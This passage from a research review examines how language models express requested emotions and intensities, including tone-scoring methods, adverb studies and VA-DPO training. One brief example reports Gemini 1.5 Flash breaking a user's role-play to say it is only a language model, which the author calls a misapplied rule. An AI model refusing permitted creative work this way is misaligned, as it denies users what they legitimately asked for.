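A score also doesn't show what the failed outputs look like. Some are neutral, and the clearest examples are the one-word answers GPT-3.5 gave to factual questions, since a correct city name can't convey disgust by itself. Users will notice these failures but will rarely be embarrassed by them.

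An output can also express the wrong emotion. *AI with Emotions* (Ishikawa and Yoshino, 2025) had nine models play characters in various emotional states. When asked for an unpleasant and highly activated state, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered a question about the future of AI without properly showing displeasure, while GPT-4 did show it. Models probably confuse similar emotions more often than opposite ones. Wang and colleagues found that Llama's internal states for anger and disgust lie close together, as do those for sadness and fear.

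Some outputs name the emotion without expressing it. *Emotion-Conditioned Text Generation through Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger, 2023) gives the example of a model that answered the prompt "Text with disgust" with "Disgust is a character in Inside Out", a fact about the Pixar film. A scorer that relies on emotion words may well count this as a success. ExpressivityBench avoids the problem by regenerating any text that contains the emotion's name.

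A model may refuse to take on the emotion. Ishikawa and Yoshino told Gemini 1.5 Flash to play a character in a given emotional state and asked what freedom meant to it. It replied, in part, "I'm just a language model, after all. My purpose is to serve you." They saw this only in that model, and it did not lower the model's score, because their classifier checked the emotion and not whether the model stayed in character.

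In the oddest misses, the model expresses the emotion but fails to answer the question correctly. Asked for the chemical formula of table salt in a sad tone, GPT-3.5 said it was "feeling a bit sad because I don't know" the formula, although it had answered all 40 factual questions correctly with no emotion in the prompt. The best prompts for each technique got between 97.5% and 97.9% of the factual answers right, missing five or six of 240. The fine-tuned version got only 90.4% right. Its replies included "I am so angry that I can't remember it", and it also got the name of the world's longest river wrong.

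A scorer that looks only at tone would count the salt reply as a success because it is unmistakably sad, but the reply would fail a customer who needed the formula. *EmoRSS* (2026) describes a similar failure when the emotion is the user's own. After the researchers added an emotional expression to a harmless question, the model reassured the user and ignored the question. A test of tone should therefore also check whether replies give users what they asked for.

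### Inability, policy and odd requests

A model that misses a requested tone may still be able to write it, and asking for the same tone in a different way can test this. Ishikawa and Yoshino specified the emotional state either as two numbers, for valence and arousal, or as a word such as "frustrated" that the model was not to use in its reply. They then used a classifier to measure how closely the reply's direction on Russell's circle of emotions matched the requested one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. Human-written texts scored only 0.68 against their own labels because the classifier made errors.

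GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.15 when prompts gave the emotion as numerical coordinates and 0.52 when they used words. It could evidently write many of these emotions but interpreted the coordinates poorly. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.44 with numbers and only 0.27 with words, so neither form works well for every model. Words worked better for five models and numbers for four.

The wording matters just as much when the request names the emotion. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger started from simple handwritten prompts such as "Text with disgust", which barely reads as a request to sound disgusted. These prompts scored an F1 of 0.22. A program then added, removed and replaced words in the prompts and kept the changes that scored better with a classifier. The resulting prompts reached 0.75 with no change to the model. Some of that gain may come from fitting the classifier's quirks, but a lack of ability is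 very unlikely to explain most of the original failures.

Outsiders have more trouble telling when a developer's policy caused the miss. Gemini's statement that it is a language model looks like trained behaviour, since developers have good reasons to stop a model from passing itself off as a person. That rule is misapplied in a role-play the user has set up.

Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training against negative content has a deeper effect in Qwen. Their evidence is that when they removed the request and instead added an emotion's direction to the model's internal activations, Qwen produced happiness and surprise more than 92% of the time, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5% of the time. I find this explanation hard to reconcile with their other results. The same model wrote angry replies 95.8% of the time when asked to. When they intervened on selected neurons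 and attention heads instead, disgust appeared in every output, while anger appeared in only 18%. If the emotion directions work badly in Qwen, that would explain the figures at least as well.

Other misses are reasonable readings of an odd or incomplete request. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, tended to produce sorrowful text when told "You are very emotional". Sorrow fits that prompt, which didn't specify an emotion. Even naming an emotion can be a legitimate way to express it. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025) point out in *MOPO* that someone posting on X might add the hashtag #anger, while a news headline would need to express anger differently.

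The request for the capital of France has a gap of this kind too. Disgust normally has a target, and the prompt doesn't specify whether the speaker dislikes Paris, the question or the person asking. The model has to invent a target, as a human writer would. A developer can supply one, for instance by asking for a guide who is disgusted at having to answer such an easy question but answers it correctly.

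The salt reply is harder to excuse, because the instruction was to answer the question and a sad reply could have included the formula. Pretending not to know the formula does give the speaker something to be sad about, and an actor improvising a scene might do the same.

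## Whether graded requests come out in order

Naming an emotion may be enough to get one angry reply, but the guard in the game has to sound angrier at the third insult than at the first. The writer therefore needs replies that get angrier as the prompt asks for more anger, even if none is exactly as angry as requested.

### A rating scale built from comparisons

Zhou and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2024. They asked six models to write at ten levels of each of five qualities: anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. For each quality, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 300 questions that could be answered at any level, such as "Why did you use my personal items without asking for permission?" The researchers asked each model to reply in three sentences, in a tone described by a short phrase such as "mildly annoyed".

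As described earlier, their anger scale rests on GPT-4's choices between pairs of texts. In the Elo system, which turns these choices into ratings, the winner of a comparison gains points and the loser drops points, and an unexpected result moves the ratings more than an expected one. Over many comparisons, the ratings settle at values that predict the judge's choices. If one text is rated $d$ points above another, the predicted chance that the judge picks it as the angrier is

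$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A step on this scale reflects how reliably a judge can tell two texts apart. If one text leads another by 100 points, the judge should order them correctly 64% of the time. The ten anger levels are about 140 points apart, which raises the figure to 69%, so GPT-4 as judge would misorder two texts from neighbouring levels 31% of the time even if both were exactly on target. The top and bottom levels are almost 1,300 points apart, and the judge should almost never misorder texts from those two.

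To avoid comparing every reply with many others, Zhou and colleagues first rated a library of 300 texts thoroughly, then compared each new reply only with library texts of similar rating. A comparison between a furious text and a serene one adds almost no information because its result is predictable. In a simulation, this method needed as few as a third of the comparisons that other methods needed. The researchers also showed pairs of texts to people, whose choices closely matched the Elo predictions over a wide range of rating gaps. The match was worse when GPT-3.5 was the judge.

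Roughly half of the ten-level anger scale separates degrees of calm. One reply at the lowest level compares truth to a gentle stream, and "I respect your opinion" falls in the fourth level. A user who wants "slightly", "fairly" and "very" angry texts is therefore working only in the other half.

### What the six models managed

The table shows each model's error, scatter and relevance. Error is how far the average text at a level lies from that level's target, scatter is the standard deviation of texts at one level, and relevance is the share of replies that GPT-4 Turbo judged relevant to the question.

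| Model | Anger: error | Scatter | Relevance | Happiness: error | Scatter | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
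| GPT-4 | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 0.99 |

Zhou and colleagues don't state the unit of their error figures. Their formula uses rating points, which would normally give much larger numbers, so they must have rescaled the results. The unit is most likely one level, because the figures for conciseness, measured by counting words, are the same size. The formula also adds up the errors at the ten levels, while their text describes an average. The average is more plausible, because if 0.51 were a sum, GPT-4 would typically miss by a twentieth of a level, which is more precise than one could expect from a choice among twenty phrases.

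On that reading, a model that always wrote at the middle of the scale would have an error of 2.5 levels. All six models did much better. They did less well on individual texts, where the scatter is usually close to a whole level and sometimes larger for happiness.

Zhou and colleagues' claims about model size don't match their table. Llama's error doesn't fall steadily from 7B to 13B to 70B for any of the five qualities. Zhou and colleagues write that it "decreases constantly" for most of them, and cite this as evidence that size may harm control, although a falling error would mean that larger models are better. For anger the error more than doubles, and for happiness the 13B model does best. The 70B model beats the 7B model only on understandability and conciseness. They also describe GPT-4 as better than the other models on every quality, but the two smaller Llama models have lower errors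 for happiness. Mixed results from three models in one family don't establish that size helps or harms control.

### Wording that suits one model

These results come from prompts fitted to each model. Zhou and colleagues wrote twenty phrases for each quality, tried them on a separate set of questions, and kept the ten that gave the best combination of low error, low scatter and high relevance. For anger, the phrases ran from "serenely peaceful" to "utterly livid, maximum anger". They assigned phrases to levels according to how the outputs scored, so much of the order in the results comes from that selection. The table shows how well a developer can do after calibration, which an ordinary user who types "very angry" hasn't done.

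Two further experiments come closer to that user's situation. In one, Zhou and colleagues chose each model's phrases by how well they worked on the other five models. In the other, they used the same ten expressions, from "extremely not" to "extremely", for every quality. The table gives the errors, measured in levels.

| Wording | GPT-4, anger | GPT-4, happiness | Llama 2 70B, anger | Llama 2 70B, happiness |
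|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for this model | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.66 |
| Chosen for the other models | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.49 | 0.96 |
| Same adverbs for every quality | 1.00 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 2.29 |

With the fixed adverbs, Llama's error for happiness was nearly as large as if it had ignored the requests. Its texts may still have been in order, because a model can miss every target by two levels in the same direction and keep perfect order. Zhou and colleagues don't report a rank correlation that would settle this. The fixed expressions are also a harsh test, because half of them contain "not", and few people would ask for a reply that is "a little bit not angry".

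The best phrase for a given level differed widely between models. To get formality level 3, GPT-4 did best with "highly inappropriate" and Llama 2 70B with "neutral", so GPT-4 told to be highly inappropriate wrote about as formally as Llama told to be neutral. Zhou and colleagues add that the order of the preferred phrases may also differ between models. Of two phrases, the one that produces angrier text in GPT-4 could then produce milder text in Llama.

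The paper gives no example of such a swap, and swaps can have harmless causes. Some phrases have no agreed order. The candidate list for anger, for example, places "neutral, balanced emotion" above "mildly annoyed" and just below "slightly upset", an order few readers would accept. Two phrases with similar average scores can also change places by chance in a small sample. Even so, a developer who has tuned a set of tone phrases on one model should test them again before moving to another.

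Steering a model's internal activations sets the intensity with a number instead of a phrase, but a higher number still doesn't guarantee stronger emotion. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, readers rated the texts as more intense at higher steering strengths for five of the six emotions. Ratings for disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength. Joy peaked at 4.63 one setting below the highest and dropped to 3.83 at the highest, while surprise hardly changed.

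### Ten intensity words, five values

Most users specify degree with adverbs, and a newer model has trouble distinguishing them in a related task. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested ten of these adverbs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. Claude received an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set the share of working time for innovation, so the task involved numbers and no prose. Tabach repeated each instruction 30 times at temperature 0, a setting at which the model nearly always picks its most probable next word.

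The ten words produced only five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 0.50 in every run, while "moderately" gave a lower median, 0.45. The stronger words gave 0.60, 0.65 or 0.70, and "drastically" and "dramatically" shared the highest value. The rank correlation between the words' expected strength and the numbers was still 0.845, because weak words mostly gave lower numbers than strong ones.

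It isn't clear how much of this is the model's fault. Tabach chose the expected order of the adverbs himself, without human participants to check it against, and people might also treat "slightly" and "marginally" as equivalent. He suggests that Claude may read "moderately" as advice to keep things moderate, which would explain why "moderately" fell below "slightly". He also didn't test a request without an adverb, so 0.50 may be what Claude produces for any request for more.

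When the instruction included the current share, the results also depended on that share. At 10% or less, the words came out in nearly the expected order, with a rank correlation above 0.91. At 75%, all ten words led to a median of 80%. At 89%, Claude made no change in any of the 30 runs for "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", but "drastically" usually produced a small increase.

The results don't carry over directly to tone. A writer has no equivalent of a round number like 0.50 to default to, and two emails can differ slightly in warmth in many ways. But users make similar requests when they revise a draft ("make it slightly warmer"). The right revision depends on how warm the draft already is, and most tests of tone levels avoid this complication by having the model write from scratch.

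### What "very" adds to a story

In a short test, Masoudian and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write stories with a positive, neutral or negative ending, then repeated the requests with "very" added. They scored the endings with VADER, the word list described earlier. The scores with and without "very" were only weakly separated, and few of either kind were near the extremes.

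Part of this may be due to the scorer. A model can make an ending sadder by making the events worse, and VADER can miss that change if the wording stays neutral. The test therefore shows only that "very" had little effect on the emotional vocabulary. Readers might have noticed a larger difference.

"Very" and similar adverbs also appear to have modest effects on human readers. In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people compare 3,207 words and short phrases, four at a time, and pick the most positive and the most negative of each four. A term's score is the share of times people picked it as most positive minus the share they picked it as most negative, so it runs from -1 to 1. The smallest difference people could reliably detect was about 0.07.

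Adding a degree adverb such as "very" or "fairly" changed a positive word's score by 0.20 on average and a negative word's by 0.17. Negating a positive word lowered its score by 0.93. The adverb's effect was too small to detect in 27% of the phrases with positive words and 33% of those with negative words, according to the counts in the paper's table (the paper's text gives 35% and 37%).

So "very" won't necessarily produce a dramatic change each time. But the comparison with GPT-4o-mini is loose, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured an adverb's effect within a phrase, while a request for a very sad ending lets the writer change the whole scene.

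### Requests with a number

Numerical targets make the intended order clear. For their sentence-replacement test, Masoudian and colleagues chose the targets at random and explained in the prompt only that -1 was the most negative sentiment and 1 the most positive. They used both stories and reviews, and scored the new sentences with VADER.

| Model | Correlation, stories | Correlation, reviews | Mean absolute error, stories | Accuracy, stories |
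|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

If the targets were spread evenly over the range, a model that always wrote a neutral sentence would have an error of 0.50, and one that always wrote a positive sentence would have an accuracy of 0.40. Gemma 2 2B did worse than both of these baselines and Llama 3.2 3B did about as well as they did, so the number in the prompt was nearly useless for controlling tone in these two models.

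The correlation $r$ between targets and scores gives a rough estimate of how often two requests come out in the wrong order. If targets and scores were jointly normal, the probability for two randomly chosen requests would be $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(r)/\pi$. This gives 45% for Gemma 2 2B, 32% for GPT-4o mini and 21% for OSS-120B, compared with 50% for random ordering. These figures average over near and distant pairs, so requests as close as 0.3 and 0.4 would be swapped more often.

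Masoudian and colleagues attribute the improvement to model size. Size isn't the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B did far better than the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. The three best models are also newer, and the paper lists Qwen 3 32B as a reasoning model. Reasoning may help with a request like "0.4", since the model can first describe how such a sentence would sound.

VADER also limits how well any model could do here. Under its formula, a sentence needs word ratings that sum to about 0.39 to score 0.1, but the word "good" alone contributes 1.9. A model that had never seen VADER's scale would find it hard to hit a small positive score except by luck. Some of the error in the table therefore comes from a mismatch between two scales.

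Researchers can run a similar test on named tones by having another model rate the text. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B instructions in the form "formality: 2/7" for 35 style qualities, alone or in groups of up to three, and had GPT-5.4 rate the results from 1 to 7. The average rating rose with the requested number, but slowly. Each one-point increase in the request raised the average rating by 0.40 points for warmth, 0.34 for friendliness, 0.17 for anger and 0.10 for tenseness. The ratings are somewhat uncertain, because a GPT-5-mini judge agreed only moderately with people on a sample of 126 texts.

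More recent commercial models have been tested on graded reading difficulty, though not on graded tone. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) asked gpt-5-mini, grok-4.1-fast and gemini-3-flash for texts at five levels. The texts were 1.7 to 3.2 school grades too easy at the two easiest levels, about 6 grades too hard at level 3, and 9 to 12 grades too hard at levels 4 and 5. Average difficulty must still have risen from level 2 to level 4, because the excess grew along with the target. These models kept the broad order and exaggerated the differences, the opposite of what Qwen3-8B did with anger. For tone, the best ordering so far is on politeness, which some 2025 models ordered almost perfectly (a later section covers that experiment).

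### How often two outputs come out reversed

Even when the averages rise in order, scatter can reverse individual texts, as in the worked example earlier. Suppose neighbouring levels have averages one step apart, and the texts at every level follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ steps. If one text is drawn independently from each of two levels $k$ steps apart, the chance that the supposedly stronger text is actually the weaker one is

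$$P(\text{reversed}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{k}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both texts vary. With a scatter of one step, the formula gives the 24% of that example for neighbouring levels, 8% for levels two apart and 1.7% for levels three apart.

Zhou and colleagues measured a scatter of close to one step. Based on their figures for GPT-4, texts requested at neighbouring levels would come out in the wrong order 25% of the time for anger and 30% for happiness. For Llama 2 13B, which scattered less, the estimates are 15% and 19%. These estimates assume that the averages for neighbouring levels are exactly one level apart, which was only roughly true.

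A high correlation between requested and generated levels can hide reversals of this kind. With ten evenly spaced levels and a scatter of one step, the correlation would be about 0.94, yet a quarter of neighbouring pairs would be in the wrong order.

Readers would disagree with the intended order even more often. The formula counts a pair as reversed when the ratings are reversed, but readers can't always tell which of two similar texts has the higher rating. If they choose as the Elo formula predicts, they would pick the text meant to be angrier as the angrier one in about 65% of comparisons between GPT-4 texts at neighbouring levels.

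Zhou and colleagues measured how much the texts at one level varied from one question to the next, and some questions lead to angrier replies than others. A reply about a stolen lunch may come out angrier than a reply about a late report at every level. When a user moves a slider to rewrite the same email, that difference cancels out because the subject stays the same. The remaining variation comes from repeated runs of the model and any scoring errors.

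Zhou and colleagues don't separate scatter between questions from scatter between runs. If differences between questions accounted for half of the variance and shifted every level equally, an overall scatter of one step would leave a scatter of 0.71 steps between runs. Two neighbouring versions of the same email would then come out in the wrong order 16% of the time instead of 24%. The 24% figure applies to a company that sends "slightly apologetic" and "fairly apologetic" emails about different problems and wants the second group to sound more sorry.

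Repeated runs can show whether a failure comes from random variation. In Tabach's experiment without a stated starting share, Claude gave the same number in all 30 runs at temperature 0 for six of the ten words. It treated "slightly" and "somewhat" alike, so more runs would not have separated them. At temperature 0.7 the numbers varied more, but the ten words still had only six different medians.

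A developer can avoid most reversals by offering fewer levels, as long as the texts at those levels differ enough in tone. With four settings placed three steps apart on the ten-level scale, neighbouring settings would be reversed about 2% of the time for GPT-4's anger and 6% for its happiness. Kim and Khalid's Llama model kept valence in fairly good order, with a rank correlation of 0.84, even though valence changed less than the prompts asked. But Zhang and colleagues' results for anger in Qwen3-8B imply that raising the request from 1 to 7 raises the rating by only about one point. If the ratings of individual texts also had a standard deviation of one point, texts requested at the two ends of the scale would be reversed 24% of the time.

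## How far the tone moves when a strong tone is requested

A model can put the requested levels in the right order and still write every text too mildly. Two linked papers from 2026 show that a test can easily miss this. In August, Kim reported that a small open model had learned to follow numerical tone targets closely, with correlations of 0.93 for valence and 0.75 for arousal. But in September, Kim and Khalid measured the gain (the slope of generated tone against requested tone) of what appears to be the same model as 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal.

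### Training a model on pairs of replies

Kim's method, VA-DPO, is a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts with one of each pair marked as better. Usually people pick the better text. Kim used a regressor instead, in five steps:

1. Take a sentence from EmoBank as the prompt and add a tag with the target valence and arousal, each between -1 and 1.
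2. Have the untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, write eight replies.
3. Score each reply with the regressor and measure its distance from the target on the valence-arousal plane.
4. Compare the replies two at a time. If one is closer to the target by more than 0.2, keep the pair and mark the closer reply as the winner.
5. Train the model to favour the winners.

The threshold in step 4 removes near ties, where the regressor's errors could easily decide the winner. For a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, the last step reduces the loss

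$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, $\pi_0$ is the probability the untrained model gave it, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser than it was before training.

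The formula takes into account which reply won, but not how close it came to the target. If the target is 1 and the best reply scores 0.2, that reply still wins.

Kim compared the trained model with several alternatives on 1,000 EmoBank test sentences.

| Method (Llama 3.1 8B) | Average distance from target | Correlation, valence | Correlation, arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt stating the target | 0.138 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
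| The same with four examples | 0.122 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuning on EmoBank sentences | 0.131 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| DPO with four broad targets | 0.107 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| VA-DPO | 0.092 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The difference is visible at least in the examples Kim chose for their large improvement. One prompt, about people laughing as they slam against a doorway, had a target that was pleasant and fairly excited. The trained model continued it with "I was completely and utterly elated as I spun her around". With the system prompt alone, the model wrote about a rush of adrenaline and a chuckle. But training also lowered the ratings that Claude gave the replies without being told which method had produced each one. The average rating for relevance fell from 3.68 to 3.11 out of 5, and the ratings for fluency and naturalness fell by about 0.3.

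### Strong requests, mild replies

Kim used EmoBank's ratings of the test sentences as targets, and most of them were mild. According to Mendes and Martins, those ratings have a standard deviation of 0.18 for valence and 0.12 for arousal on a scale from -1 to 1. If they followed a bell curve, a model that always wrote at the corpus average would miss the target by only about 0.19. The trained model missed by 0.092, about half as much. That is an improvement, but it is little evidence of how the model handles requests near the ends of the scale.

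Kim and Khalid tested the ends of each scale directly. They used a fixed set of prompts and varied the requested valence from -1 to 1 with arousal at 0, then varied arousal the same way with valence at 0. Their baseline appears to be the same model as Kim's, because the two have the same average distance from EmoBank targets and the same figures for variety of wording. When asked for a valence of 1, it wrote replies that averaged about 0.19.

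If the tone of the replies changes linearly with the tone requested, with a gain of 0.26, replies to a request for -1 would have a tone of about -0.33. The model would then miss the requested tone by 0.81 at the pleasant end and 0.67 at the unpleasant end. The average error, 0.74, is close to the 0.75 that Kim and Khalid report for the extremes.

Some of their sample texts seem to contradict this. For a target of 0.50 the same model wrote a reply that scored 0.27, and for a target of -0.56 it wrote one that scored -0.37. Both scores were more than half of the target value, and the first reply was more pleasant than the average reply to a request for 1. The prompts probably explain the difference. The target of 0.50 came with the sentence "And the last lesson – have fun", which is itself pleasant, so a reply that suited the subject would already be somewhat pleasant. In the test with fixed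 prompts, the subject stays the same while the requested tone changes, so any change in tone has to come from the tag. Both situations will come up in a writing tool, where making a parking notice very warm depends more on the tone setting than making a congratulation very warm does.

### The candidate-pool explanation

Kim and Khalid trace the undershoot to the replies that the untrained model writes in step 2. Training can only reward these replies, so it can't reward an ecstatic one if the model didn't write any. They took the reply farthest from neutral for each prompt, and the average distance was only about 0.22 for valence and 0.13 for arousal.

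The model may learn very little from such a pool. Suppose the request is for a valence of 1, and the eight replies score between 0.02 and 0.20, with equal arousal. Their distances from the target range from 0.80 to 0.98. No two differ by more than 0.2, so step 4 discards all 28 pairs and the model learns nothing from this prompt. If one of the replies had scored 0.70 instead, it would have been at least 0.50 closer to the target than each of the other seven, which would have produced seven useful pairs.

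To check whether the text tag was the problem, Kim and Khalid replaced it with learned control tokens. A small network converted the two target numbers into a few vectors, which went in front of the prompt. The valence gain was no higher, at 0.20 or 0.21 in the two versions for which they measured it. This makes it less likely that the tag's wording is the whole problem, but the evidence is weak. Every version with learned tokens was also less accurate than the text tag on ordinary EmoBank targets, so a better way of passing on the request might still raise the gain.

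To fix this, they made the pool more extreme. They drew targets uniformly from the whole valence-arousal square instead of from EmoBank, and they sampled sixteen replies per prompt at a temperature of 1.2, compared with Kim's eight at 0.9. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely to be chosen. A word nine times as likely as another at temperature 1 is about eleven times as likely at 0.9, but only about six times as likely at 1.2.

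| Model and training | Valence gain | Arousal gain | Valence error at the extremes | Distance on EmoBank targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, EmoBank targets | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uniform targets | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.111 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uniform targets and hotter, larger pool | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3-8B, uniform targets and hotter, larger pool | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.092 |

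The valence gain of 0.40 is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A request for a valence of 1 now produced about 0.38, twice as much as before. For a headline about a Canadian breakthrough on autism, the first model described the news as "a very encouraging development", and the new one wrote "I'm thrilled to hear about the latest breakthrough in autism research!"

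The remedy barely changed the arousal gain in Llama, which went from 0.13 to 0.14, a difference well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.07). Even the most activated replies in the hotter pool averaged only about 0.15, which fits the explanation. Qwen's pool reached higher arousal, and so did its trained model.

### What the remedy leaves open

The remedy changed the targets, the temperature and the number of replies, and Kim and Khalid acknowledge that they can't separate the three effects. Their table does partly isolate the effect of the targets. Uniform targets alone raised Llama's valence gain from 0.26 to 0.33, half of the total improvement, though this rests on one training run per recipe.

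A second possible cause of that half is that the model was unfamiliar with extreme tags. With EmoBank targets, it rarely saw a tag such as 0.9 in training, so it had little basis for interpreting one at test time. Uniform targets make these tags familiar, but they also lead the untrained model to attempt stronger replies, which may make the pool more extreme. Training on uniform targets with the most extreme replies removed from the pool could separate the two causes. If the gain still rose, unfamiliar tags would be part of the cause.

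The other half came from sampling more replies at a higher temperature, and the temperature probably contributed more than the number of replies. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of sixteen is 1.77 above it. Doubling the number of replies therefore raises the best score by only about a third of a standard deviation on average.

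A mild pool gives training little to work with, but it doesn't strictly limit how strongly the model can write. A pair in which 0.2 beats 0.0 can teach the model that happier is better for this tag, and the model may apply that beyond the pool's range. The estimate of -0.33 for the most unpleasant request is already farther from neutral than the pool's 0.22.

Kim and Khalid state that the remedy raised valence gain by about 54% in both models. Llama's gain rose from 0.26 to 0.40. Qwen also undershot after the remedy, with a gain of 0.44, but they don't report its gain beforehand, so this figure doesn't show how much the remedy helped.

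### Does ordinary prompting undershoot too?

Kim and Khalid conclude that instruction-tuned models systematically undershoot the requested tone, but they measured gain only in models trained for the task, which received numbers instead of words. They did not measure it in chatbots asked to write "very excitedly", the example that opens their paper.

Two of Kim's baselines come closer because they involve no training, but Kim reports only their correlations and distances, which don't determine the gain. Given the spread of EmoBank's ratings, a valence gain of 0.3 would fit the figures for the system prompt about as well as a gain of 0.9.

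Even the correlation of 0.80 for the system prompt is hard to interpret. Each target was the rating of the sentence the model was answering, so a model that ignored the target and matched the mood of that sentence would also get a positive correlation. Kim doesn't report a run with no target in the prompt, which would show how high that correlation would be. The system prompt also only told the model to respond with a given valence and arousal, without explaining the scale. A fuller prompt might well do better, as the four examples did.

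The untrained model wrote the candidate pool, so the pool also gives some evidence of how far prompting alone moves the tone. Kim and Khalid say this model rarely produces extreme replies even when asked to, but they don't report which tones were requested for the replies behind the 0.22 average. If the requested tones were 1 and -1, the gain from prompting alone was at most 0.22, because the average reply can't be farther from neutral than the most extreme one. If they were the mild EmoBank targets, the pool was mild as requested.

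The numerical requests described in the last section provide better evidence on prompting. Zhang and colleagues' slopes for Qwen3-8B, such as 0.40 for warmth and 0.17 for anger, are gains because requests and ratings both ran from 1 to 7. GPT-5.4 rated the text, rather than a regressor trained on EmoBank, so undershoot in a small prompted model doesn't depend on Kim's training or scorer. Zhang and colleagues also got stronger control from the same kind of request by adjusting word probabilities as the model wrote, which suggests that prompting alone didn't use the model's full ability.

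Larger models may undershoot much less when the prompt's wording is tailored to them. With phrases chosen for GPT-4, the model missed the ten anger levels used by Zhou and colleagues by about half a level on average, if the reported errors are in levels. That requires a gain of at least about 0.7. With the same adverbs for every quality, the average error was a full level, which allows a gain as low as 0.45. These gains are lower limits on a scale based on pairwise comparisons, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.26, but they are still evidence against generalizing 0.26 to all instruction-tuned models.

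Masoudian and colleagues found few story endings near either extreme when they prompted GPT-4o-mini. Neither Kim nor Kim and Khalid tested the writing of a commercial model, so their figures describe only small open models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 or 8 billion parameters. The gain of a current frontier model could be much higher, and a developer would have to measure it.

### Does the scorer flatten the scale?

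A low gain can also come from the scorer, because a regressor trained mostly on mild sentences may compress the scale. When it can't distinguish a sentence that should score 0.3 from one that should score 0.9, training on squared error leads it to predict a value in between.

This flattening can be estimated. Suppose the regressor's scores are right on average, in the sense that sentences it scores at 0.3 have human ratings that average 0.3. Then the slope of its scores against the human ratings equals the square of the correlation between them. Kim reports concordance correlations instead, and under the same assumption a concordance of $c$ gives a slope of

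$$\frac{c}{2 - c}.$$

The concordance was 0.79 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, so the slopes are about 0.65 and 0.38. A model that people judged to follow every request perfectly would have measured gains equal to these slopes, not 1. Dividing the observed gains by the slopes gives 0.40 for valence and 0.34 for arousal.

On this estimate, the undershoot remains but is smaller, and most of the difference between the two axes comes from the scorer. The estimate could be off in either direction. Random error in the human ratings makes the regressor look flatter than it is. But the slopes apply to ordinary EmoBank sentences, and the regressor may flatten more on texts stronger than almost anything in its training data.

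*Towards More Accurate Prediction of Human Empathy and Emotion in Text* (2024) gives direct evidence of such flattening in a similar task. Its models were trained to predict how much empathy and distress people reported in essays, on a scale from 1 to 7. The predictions varied much less than the real ratings, and the errors were largest at the ends of the scale. Judge models can also flatten ratings. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Qwen3-8B's ratings varied only about half as much as people's.

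Kim and Khalid answer the objection by finding the same undershoot with a second regressor, but that regressor was also trained on EmoBank and could flatten the scale in the same way. Flattening could also produce some of the evidence for the candidate-pool explanation. They observe that arousal has both the milder pool and the lower gain, but they measured both with the same regressor, and a regressor that is weak on arousal would lower both figures.

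The regressor can't explain everything, because it stayed the same while Llama's valence gain rose from 0.26 to 0.40. It could therefore register stronger text when the model wrote it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide another check in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They changed the same Llama model's internal activations instead of its prompt and scored the replies with a different regressor, trained on EmoBank. Converted to a scale from -1 to 1, the strongest settings moved average valence from about 0.03 up to 0.40 or down to -0.34, and raised arousal from 0.15 to 0.40.

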